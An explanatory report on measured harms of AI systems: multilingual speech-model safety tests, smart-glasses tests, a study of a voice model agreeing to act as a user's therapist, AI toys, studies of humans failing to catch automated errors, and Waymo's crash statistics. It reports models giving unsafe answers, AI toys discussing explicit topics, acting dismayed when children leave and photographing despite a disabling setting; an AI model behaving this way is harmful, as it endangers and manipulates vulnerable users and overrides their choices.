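Savoldi and colleagues tested requests that were harmful no matter who made them. Fifty-two researchers recorded requests about crime, drugs, sex, self-harm and weapons, along with statements expressing stereotypes, in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Many of these would be deliberate misuse, but a person who asks about self-harm may be in danger themselves.

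The eight models gave unsafe answers to 5.1 percent of the English requests and to 10 percent of those in the other languages. The openly available models caused most of this gap. Voxtral's rate reached 28 percent in Spanish and French, about 15 percentage points above its rate in English. The three commercial models gave unsafe answers to at most 3.1 percent of requests overall. Developers often don't check for such gaps, or at least don't publish the results. The team reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that only three had any reported safety evaluation in a language other than English.

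GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model, but 9.9 percent of its answers were safe only because it had misunderstood the request. Better speech recognition could therefore make such a model less safe unless its refusals also improve. Several open models gave harmful or borderline answers more often when a written request came with a recording of silence or background noise than when it came alone. A text-only safety test is therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model would be in a smart speaker.

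Smart glasses add a camera to the voice assistant. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (October 2026) combined 2,902 harmful requests with short videos filmed from the wearer's point of view and gave them to ten models. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 15.9 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 to almost 87 percent for a small open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. All seven models that could answer aloud did between 1.4 and 8.4 points worse when the request endangered the wearer than when it endangered somebody in view.

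The team also asked nine models to name the action in each request and the harm it could cause. Every model scored lowest on requests that endangered the wearer. Muse Spark identified both the action and the harm in 65 percent of these, compared with 92.4 percent of requests that endangered a visible person. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice. This is sometimes appropriate, since adults may take risks, but not if the wearer hasn't noticed the danger.

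Even when the models identified the harm in a request, they refused or offered a safer alternative only about half the time. Han and colleagues found a similar result when they tested children's voices, with one model and a tenth of the requests. Across five synthetic voices, the unsafe rate stayed between 68.3 and 72.1 percent, with no significant difference between children and adults.

### A request for a therapist

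Some harm may build up over a conversation in which no single answer looks dangerous. Kim and colleagues at Microsoft wrote 38 conversations for gpt-realtime in which a user gradually discloses a problem such as depression, bereavement or thoughts of suicide. In the seventh and last turn, the user asks the model either to be a constant presence, for example by checking in every day, or to take on a human role such as therapist. A user who hears "yes" may come to rely on the assistant instead of seeking help from people.

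The model accepted in 22 of the 38 conversations when it answered aloud and in 24 when it answered in text. This difference is well within chance, so the experiment gives no evidence that speaking makes acceptance more likely. The voice also did not become warmer at the critical moment. The spoken answers were then about 4.5 seconds shorter on average than in the first three turns, and were also faster, lower in pitch and quieter.

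The high acceptance rate in both forms is the more worrying result. An assistant that agrees to check in every day may not be able to. But the answers often pointed users to other help as well, and the experiment did not follow real users to see whether they became dependent. Only eight conversations concerned self-harm or suicide, too few to estimate a rate for the most dangerous cases.

### Synthetic voices and automatic judges

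In all four tests, researchers sent audio to the underlying models, not to voice assistants as customers use them. A company may add its own instructions, filters and limits to a model. Automatic scoring makes it possible to test thousands of replies, but it can introduce errors of its own.

| Test | Voices | Models | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly synthetic | Three commercial, three open | Language model, compared with three people on 480 replies |
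| Savoldi and colleagues | 26 volunteers in the published results | Three commercial, five open | Language model, compared with people on 250 replies |
| Han and colleagues | Synthetic | Three commercial, seven open | Language model, compared with three people on 225 replies |
| Kim and colleagues | One synthetic voice | One commercial | Language model, with two people rating warmth in 30 clips |

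Synthetic speech lets researchers change one feature of a voice while keeping the words the same. Wang and colleagues checked whether using it affected their results by having three adults re-record some of the requests. The average safety and privacy scores changed by no more than 3.2 points, which is reassuring for the results on anger and background voices. They did not repeat the tests of children's voices or slurred speech with real recordings, so those two results are less certain.

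The automatic judges read text, so they could miss harm conveyed by tone of voice. Ivry and Watanabe (2026) found in *LALM-as-a-Judge* that audio can contain evidence of unsafe speech that a transcript lacks, but that adding the audio did not improve every judge. Human listeners in the same study caught about 97 percent of the unsafe dialogues but also marked about 15 percent of the safe ones as unsafe.

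### Talking toys

Tests of toys examine something closer to what a customer buys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) was the first annual safety survey by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, to include toys with AI chatbots. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the group tested a stuffed rocket, a teddy bear and two robots, all marketed for children between 3 and 12. Some would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth or suggest where to find matches and knives, and some acted dismayed when the user wanted to leave. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that child advocates also warned about privacy and about toys displacing time with other people.

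OpenAI cut ties with FoloToy, the maker of the teddy bear, but Futurism found that Amazon still sold other AI bears advertised as running on OpenAI's models. In a March 2026 letter, US senators wrote that a search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results (Office of Senator Duckworth, 2026). The test covered only four toys, so it cannot show how many of those products share the same faults.

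Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that PIRG's 2026 tests again found AI toys giving explicit information and potentially dangerous advice. One toy took photographs even though testers had turned on a setting to prevent this. The Miko 3 robot had improved. It protested less when testers ended a conversation, and parents could now turn off its chatbot.

By early December 2026, Amazon had removed AI toys from eight brands, including Miko and Curio, but had missed a few toys, according to Fairplay, a child advocacy group that had asked for the removal. Amazon says that sellers of such toys need prior approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Miko's toys were removed even though the company says that PIRG found Miko's safeguards the most consistent, so a toy's removal does not show that it did poorly in tests. Fairplay wants Amazon to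 make the approval process public, because it is unclear how Amazon will decide which toys may return.

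## Experiments on the people meant to catch the errors

Driver assistance, police face search and voice assistants all rely on people to catch their mistakes. A driver should brake when the car doesn't, an investigator should reject a wrong match, and the owner of a smart speaker should notice when it has misheard. Experiments suggest that people catch fewer of these errors than they are expected to. The evidence is fairly good for driving and face recognition, but limited for voice assistants.

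### Drivers who take over and drivers who supervise

In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton at the University of Southampton measured how long drivers need to take back control when the car asks them to. They tested 26 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 seconds for drivers reading a magazine. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds. The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds to take back control.

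Drivers take back control from an automated car faster when the situation is urgent. In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeovers, many of them with a hazard ahead, and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. But a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic. Zhenji Lu and colleagues in the Netherlands showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their placements improved with longer clips up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their estimates of the other cars' speeds kept improving up to 20 seconds.

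Takeover times matter most for Level 3 cars. A driver who supervises Level 2 assistance may get no signal to take over, because the software often doesn't detect its own mistake. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested drivers on this harder task on a track in 2018. For about half an hour, 76 people supervised a car that steered and braked almost perfectly behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary object, and the test car did not brake. Twenty-one people (28 percent) hit the object.

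Most of the drivers were not distracted. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road. Many drivers who crashed were looking at the object but expected the car to deal with it. After half an hour of faultless driving, they apparently trusted the car despite the instructions. A camera that checks where the driver is looking would not detect this failure, unlike that of the operator in the fatal Uber test, who was looking at a phone.

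Watching for faults also gets harder as the software improves, because a driver who sees one fault a year has little reason to expect one today. Track experiments can't reproduce the trust that builds over a year of driving, so they may understate the problem. On the other hand, the Volvo researchers staged a fault for every driver, whereas most real journeys contain none as serious.

### Remote staff who advise driverless cars

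A robotaxi has no supervising driver, but it can send a request for help to a remote worker. In Waymo's system, as the company described it in 2024, the car sends a question and live camera views, for example when cones block a lane, and the worker answers or suggests a path. The car's software keeps control and may reject the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. Cruise, a rival that has since closed, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time and that one worker covered 15 to 20 cars.

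These ratios make sense only if the car signals for help when it needs it. A worker who covers 40 cars can't watch them all, so no worker is alerted when the software makes an error with full confidence. Remote help therefore has the same weakness as the reject option described earlier.

When a car requests help, the remote worker starts with no knowledge of the scene, much like the people in the Dutch experiment. A stationary car can usually wait ten seconds for an answer, though it may be blocking traffic, but a moving car often can't. Public figures on how often remote workers give wrong answers are lacking, and would be more useful than the number of workers.

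### Choosing from a list of eight faces

Investigators have much more time than drivers, but comparing two photographs of a stranger is still hard. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested this with the kind of list that a face search produces. The researchers used Cognitec software, a later version of which searches the UK's Police National Database. For each passport applicant, the software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

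| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent, slightly more than the passport staff, but would never have caught a fraud. Years in the job made no difference to accuracy. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reported an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which passport officers accepted 14 percent of "fraudulent" photographs even with the person standing in front of them.

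The examiners did better because they picked the wrong face less often, though they missed the right face as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill in a police search, since a wrong pick puts an innocent person at risk. But with only seven examiners, their true average could plausibly lie anywhere from the mid-50s to the mid-80s.

A face search makes the reviewer's task harder in one respect, because the software fills the list with the people, out of millions, who look most like the person being searched for. The passport photographs were of good quality, though many were taken years apart and two-thirds of the applicants were children or young people. Police images are often recent but of poor quality.

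In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 people two simulated searches, each with a surveillance image and three candidates. All the candidates were innocent, so the correct answer was "none of them", but 74 percent of participants accused somebody in one search and 57 percent did in the other. This shows how readily people choose someone even when they can choose nobody. The percentages are a poor guide to how trained investigators would perform, because the participants were members of the public recruited online and most failed an attention check.

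### When the computer shows its verdict

Reviewers usually know what the software concluded. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how this knowledge affects people's judgments. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label on each pair, supposedly from a computer or another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for some of them and "different people" for the rest, so the labels contained no information about the correct answer.

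Volunteers wrongly matched 25 percent of the pairs that showed different people when the label said "same", and 17 percent when it said "different". Without a label the figure was 19 percent. There are two possible explanations. The label may distract people from the faces, or it may change how much resemblance they require before they say "same". Howard and colleagues separated the two with standard measures from the psychology of perception:

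sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of same-person pairs that people correctly match, *F* is the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly match, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well people tell the pairs apart, and the criterion measures how cautious they are about answering "same". Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" ones, a gap within the margin of error. The criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05. People could see the differences about equally well with either label, but they required less resemblance to answer "same" when the label was "same".

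The effect of eight percentage points is smaller than the error that remains without any label, so hiding the computer's verdict would remove only part of the problem. The verdict's influence also depends on how hard the faces are to compare. It was greater when the faces were masked, as indicated by the title of a follow-up by Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*.

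Testing people with uninformative labels is artificial, because real software is usually right. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people a simulated system and told them, correctly, that it was right for 92.3 percent of face pairs. Participants first judged each pair on their own, then saw the system's answer and gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, still below the 92.3 percent they would have scored by copying the system every time.

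In the published counts, the system's advice led people to correct a wrong answer 1,513 times and to abandon a right one 138 times. Trusting the system was therefore a good policy on average, by about 11 to 1. But the people were supposed to catch the system's errors, and on the pairs of faces where it was wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its verdict. They were most likely to defer to it when they had only guessed. The faces had disappeared by the time they saw the verdict, so they couldn't look again, whereas an investigator could.

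Rare errors are also easier to miss. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people missed about a quarter of the mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only a tenth of the pairs were. In the paper's own experiments, where a tenth of the pairs were mismatched, the software made no mistakes and no participant did as well.

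These results are less reassuring for police searches than the 11 to 1 figure suggests. A system that compares two photographs can be right 92 percent of the time, but a search with no minimum similarity score returns possible matches even when the offender isn't in the gallery. Accepting any of those matches is then always wrong.

### Why a photo line-up repeats the search

After a face search produces a candidate, police often show a witness that person's photograph among photographs of other people. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, argues that a witness who picks the candidate adds little evidence beyond the search result. It makes this argument in a Florida lawsuit for Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 after a false match to a man who had tried to lure a child from a restaurant.

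In an ordinary line-up, the suspect's photograph is shown with photographs of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that good fillers draw mistaken picks away from an innocent suspect. Fillers don't provide this protection if the suspect stands out from them.

After a false match, the innocent suspect stands out in a lineup. The software has searched millions of photographs for the face most like the offender's, so the suspect resembles the offender. Police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect, and these fillers will usually look less like the offender than the suspect does. The witness looks for the face closest to the offender they remember and picks the suspect. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the result as "the same algorithmic error surfacing twice".

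A witness's pick is weaker evidence when an innocent suspect looks like the offender, as an example with invented numbers shows. The strength of the evidence is the chance that a witness picks a guilty suspect divided by the chance of picking an innocent one. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 50 percent of the time and, when the offender isn't in the line-up, still pick someone 60 percent of the time. With six equally plausible faces, an innocent suspect gets a sixth of those picks, or 10 percent. The ratio is 50 to 10, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by five. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike who gets two-thirds of those picks, or 40 percent, the ratio is only 50 to 40. A detective who began with even odds should be 83 percent sure of the suspect's guilt after a pick from the fair line-up, but only 56 percent sure after a pick from the line-up with the lookalike.

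A larger gallery makes this worse because it is likely to contain a closer lookalike. Choosing fillers who match the witness's description, rather than the candidate's face, wouldn't fully solve the problem, because no description is as specific as a face search.

The ACLU goes slightly too far in saying that the witness's pick "merely repeats" the match. A witness may remember details that the camera missed, and a witness's rejection of the candidate is useful evidence of innocence. By the ACLU's count, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of 15 known wrongful arrests after face searches. This shows that a witness can repeat a face search's mistake, but not how often line-ups mislead, because nobody has counted the cases in which a witness cleared a candidate.

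Evidence is independent if an innocent lookalike would be no more likely to fit it than anyone else. Fingerprints, DNA, phone locations, card payments and work records can meet this test. A second officer's comparison of the same two photographs does not, and neither does a match from a second face recognition program.

The complaint says that police already had evidence of this kind about Dillon. A witness had described the suspect as a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A search of number plate cameras found no sign of his vehicles in the county around the time of the crime. He could have travelled in another car, but together the two facts made the match implausible. The complaint also alleges that the witness who picked him from the line-up had not seen the crime and, according to CBS News, that police never showed the child photographs. These are one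 side's allegations, and the court has not yet ruled on them.

### Listening for mistakes

A smart speaker's mistakes are harder to check because users can't look back at speech. In 2018 Jonggi Hong and Leah Findlater tested whether people notice wrong words in a transcript when a computer reads it back to them. Participants missed more than half of the errors. Many misrecognised words sound like the right ones, which is why the software confused them, so a listener can easily mistake "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen milligrams".

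Errors are easier to catch in writing, at least for professionals. Li Zhou and colleagues examined 217 medical notes that doctors in the US had dictated. The speech recognition software got 7.4 percent of the words wrong. Professional transcriptionists reduced this to 0.4 percent, and the doctors' own review then reduced it only to 0.3 percent. The two studies used different errors and people, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the owner of a speaker without a screen is in a position more like that of Hong and Findlater's participants than that of a transcriptionist.

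Unwanted recordings are even easier to overlook. Nathan Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers in 2019 and found that almost half did not know that the companies kept their recordings and that they could review them. Only a quarter had ever used this safeguard and reviewed their recordings.

Users often ask for advice because they lack the knowledge they would need to recognise a bad answer. In Bickmore and colleagues' 2018 experiment, the participants who reported potentially harmful actions had evidently not recognised the problem. More recently, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed 300 people written medical answers from doctors and from a language model. People rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers. A spoken answer gives people less opportunity to spot a contradiction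 than a written one they can reread, although few studies have compared the two directly.

### Remedies and what they achieve

Driver monitoring can keep people's attention on the road, but only if its sensor measures attention well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people for a month as they learned to use Tesla's Autopilot in a car that checked for pressure on the steering wheel. They received 3,858 warnings. Over time they let fewer warnings escalate, partly because they had learned the timing. They would touch the wheel briefly and go back to what they were doing. Drivers would find it harder to get around a camera aimed at their eyes. But the Volvo experiment suggests that some attentive drivers will still react too late, so monitoring is at best a partial remedy.

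Training people to compare faces has had disappointing results. Alice Towler and colleagues evaluated four professional courses in 2019. Courses lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93 percent of trainees thought they had improved. A three-day course helped modestly. Selecting staff by testing them looks more promising, because individual scores among the passport staff and examiners in the 2015 experiment ranged from 20 to 85 percent. Few agencies seem to provide even basic training. Stewart and Kukucka cite an official US report that found untrained users had run nearly 60,000 face searches across seven government agencies.

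The evidence is less clear on what reviewers should see. Stewart and Kukucka told participants that one of three candidates, chosen at random, had committed similar crimes before. Of the people who accused somebody, 51 percent chose that candidate, about twice as many as chose either of the others. Hiding criminal records from reviewers therefore seems an easy improvement. Random similarity scores made faces look more alike to participants but did not change whom they accused. Mueller and colleagues found that people who saw only the verdict of accurate software were more inclined to say "match", and more overconfident about difficult pairs, than people who saw its score. One compromise is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score. This reveals the score's influence but doesn't remove it, since participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment also answered first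 and still abandoned correct answers.

Stewart and Kukucka also recommend blind second review, in which another reviewer compares the faces without knowing what the first one decided. They did not test it, but other research supports it indirectly. Howard and colleagues found that a verdict swayed people equally whether it supposedly came from a human or a computer, so a second reviewer who knows the first answer is a weaker check. If two reviewers each wrongly accept a quarter of false matches, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only about 6 percent, though the real benefit will be smaller because a close lookalike tends to fool both people. P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that combining the separate judgements of a facial examiner and a good algorithm worked better than combining those of two examiners, presumably because people and software make somewhat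 different mistakes.

A voice assistant could help users catch errors by reading a risky request back before acting on it. Hong and Findlater found that pauses between the words helped people notice errors, but playing the sentence twice did not. For a request that includes a dose, the assistant could instead ask the user to say the dose again and compare the two transcripts. The user would then not have to hear the difference between "fifteen" and "fifty", though the software could still make the same transcription error twice.

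## Rates of harm measured in use

A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by exposure. In a laboratory test, the testers know both numbers. In everyday use, outsiders often see only a count of reported harms, which depends on three things:

reported harms = *r* × *E* × *p*

Here *r* is the true rate of harm per unit of use, *E* is the exposure (the amount of use), and *p* is the share of harms that somebody notices and reports. If reports double in a year, the system may have become twice as dangerous, people may have used it twice as much, or journalists may have started to pay attention. Calculating *r* from the number of reports requires knowing both *E* and *p*.

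Of the three technologies, self-driving cars come closest to having the data needed to calculate a rate of harm. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage for each city, and since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars, including many that a human driver would not report. Police records and official mileage estimates provide crash counts and mileage for human drivers, though less completely.

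Even with good data, it is easy to compare a robotaxi's crash rate with the wrong human rate. The right one is crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done as well as they did, but looks twice as bad against a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In the US in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

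### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The crash numbers in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

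| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The human benchmark starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would have understated the human crash rate on the streets Waymo uses.

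Waymo then corrects for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent go unreported, so Waymo divides human drivers' injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. The estimate is national and may not fit each city. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Police are likely to miss some of those too, so the comparison probably favours human drivers a little.

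The last step adjusts for location, because a fleet that works mainly downtown meets more hazards than the average driver in the county. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by its own driving:

benchmark = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here *w* is the share of Waymo's miles in an area and *r* is the human crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70 percent of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 4.8. The adjustment can't account for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more night driving than other cars, their benchmark is too low.

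### Three serious crashes where 58 were expected

A count as small as three could be strongly affected by chance. If crashes occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95 percent interval for its average is 0.6 to 8.8. With an average of 0.6, three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, and with an average of 8.8, three or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing by the benchmark of 58 gives between 1 and 15 percent of the human rate, a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. The benchmark isn't exact, as this calculation assumes, but an error in it would have to be very large to eliminate the difference.

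How individual crashes are classified matters more. A crash counts as serious only if a police report says that someone suffered an incapacitating injury or died. If Waymo can't obtain the report in time, it marks the crash "unknown". If five such crashes turned out to be serious, the count would rise from three to eight and the reduction would fall to 86 percent.

New crashes can also change the count quickly. In July 2026, just after the data end, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo robotaxi, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury anywhere in the chain of collisions, so this one would count against its car if the police report records the injury as incapacitating, even though the robotaxi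 seems not to have been at fault.

Injury crashes of all severities are numerous enough to show change over time. Subtracting Waymo's earlier figures, which ran to the end of March, from the June figures leaves roughly 28 injury crashes in the second quarter. Human drivers would have had about 160. The reduction in that quarter was therefore also around 80 to 85 percent, which is some evidence that recent software updates and new streets had not made the cars much less safe.

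### What the mileage can say about deaths

To show that it was no deadlier than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive 272 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, counted three fatal collisions involving its cars by late August 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Arizona that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, and another car then struck him.

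Waymo publishes no comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small. A rough one is possible with figures from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on ordinary streets. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, so 271.3 million miles would have brought about six. (The national figure of 1.10 counts deaths and not vehicles, and includes freeways.)

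If all three fatal collisions happened by the end of June, Waymo had half the six expected at human drivers' rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90 percent fewer than expected to 46 percent more. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. If only two happened by then, the chance of having that few would be 6 percent. The record is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human-driven cars.

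The 95 percent reduction in serious injuries also can't be taken as a reduction in deaths, because Waymo counts both in one category. Its published rates imply two such crashes in the Bay Area and one in the Phoenix area. The two deaths described above occurred in those areas, so most of the three "serious" crashes were probably fatal. In the human data, only about one in ten would be. The difference may be due to chance, since the numbers are so small, or the cars may prevent most serious crashes except those in which someone else drives into them very fast.

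As indirect evidence, Waymo cites a simulation based on fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Such reconstructions have the same limits here as in tests before release.

### Checks by an insurer and outside researchers

Insurance claims avoid the problem of unreported crashes, because an injured person has a financial reason to come forward. Jang (2026) reports in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that a study by the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found nine claims for damage to other people's property and two for injuries. These were 88 and 92 percent fewer than expected with human drivers, which implies about 75 and 25 claims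 over the same distance. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent when the comparison included only recent car models, which have better safety equipment, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

The study is only partly independent. Waymo collaborated on it, and three of the six people who wrote an earlier version also co-wrote Waymo's own crash comparisons. Two injury claims is also a very small number, and injured people sometimes claim long after a crash.

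Chen and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, had no such connection to the company's research. In 2024 they compared Uber drivers, automated cars with a supervisor, and driverless cars from Waymo and Cruise on San Francisco's ordinary streets. Supervised cars crashed about as often per mile as Uber drivers, while Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than Uber drivers and Cruise's crashed more often. Chen and Shladover thought the samples were too small to show whether automated cars were safer. But the difference between the two companies is a good reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about robotaxis in general.

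The IIHS study is the most useful outside check so far. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes in which a human was driving, which left 736, and judged 22 percent of these reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers (interval 60 to 75 percent). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as in Waymo's analysis.

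The researchers acknowledge that their judgements about which crashes were reportable are subjective. They checked them against a separate field in the federal data, which recorded police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they had judged not reportable and 68 percent of those they had judged reportable. A Waymo spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses". The study does support those analyses, but it relies, as they do, on mileage that Waymo publishes and crash descriptions that Waymo wrote.

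### Why San Francisco matters so much

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds. Poor data on human drivers' crashes probably explains part of the disagreement. Waymo (2025) reports in its release notes that California police records systematically miss crashes that cause only property damage, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

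That doesn't explain the difference in injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark for the Bay Area is 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27, or 1.87 after the same correction for unreported crashes. The correction is not the cause, since the corrected figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles agree almost perfectly with Waymo's. Much of the gap is presumably legitimate, because the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including suburbs where Waymo has driven little. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark, so the headline result depends heavily on this one adjustment.

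The table below recalculates the reduction in injury crashes under harsher assumptions.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes expected | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As Waymo publishes it | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 696 | 74% |
| IIHS rate for San Francisco | 625 | 71% |
| Both changes | 425 | 57% |

Both changes almost certainly overcorrect, because many injury crashes do go unreported and Waymo does drive in dense parts of the city. Waymo's cars still do much better after these changes, so the direction of the result is much more certain than the figure of 82 percent.

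### Which crashes the cars avoid

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and can include every operator. A language model sorted the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human one, depending on which crashes counted as reportable.

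Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so among human drivers the ratio of striking to struck is one to one. For automated cars it was 0.12, so they were struck about eight times for each time they struck someone. Abrupt braking could also produce this ratio by causing others to hit the automated car. That explanation is less likely because Teoh and colleagues, who had mileage data, found that Waymo's cars were struck from behind about 40 percent less often per mile than human drivers, though the uncertainty interval for this result just includes no difference.

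Jang's paper is a preprint by one author. The language model's crash types matched the structured federal data only 74 percent of the time, and its classifications tended to follow the operator's account of events. The model identified seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang therefore used the structured data for the rear-end result. The mix of crash types also can't show whether a fleet is safe, because a company's share of turning crashes would fall if it had more crashes of other kinds.

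### What critics say the rate leaves out

Many robotaxis are empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 percent of Waymo's reportable driverless crashes involved an empty car. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often automated and human crashes cause an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82 percent. This is convincing evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole result, though they probably explain part of the reduction in injuries.

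Another objection is that the average human driver is a weak benchmark because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. Waymo answers that its cars replace the average driver, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Both points are fair. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a baseline but also write that a lower crash rate doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe".

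Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which its car hit something or was hit, so the rate leaves out some harms. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of federal crash reports by the newsletter Understanding AI, describes one example. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell over 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. The comparison excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo.

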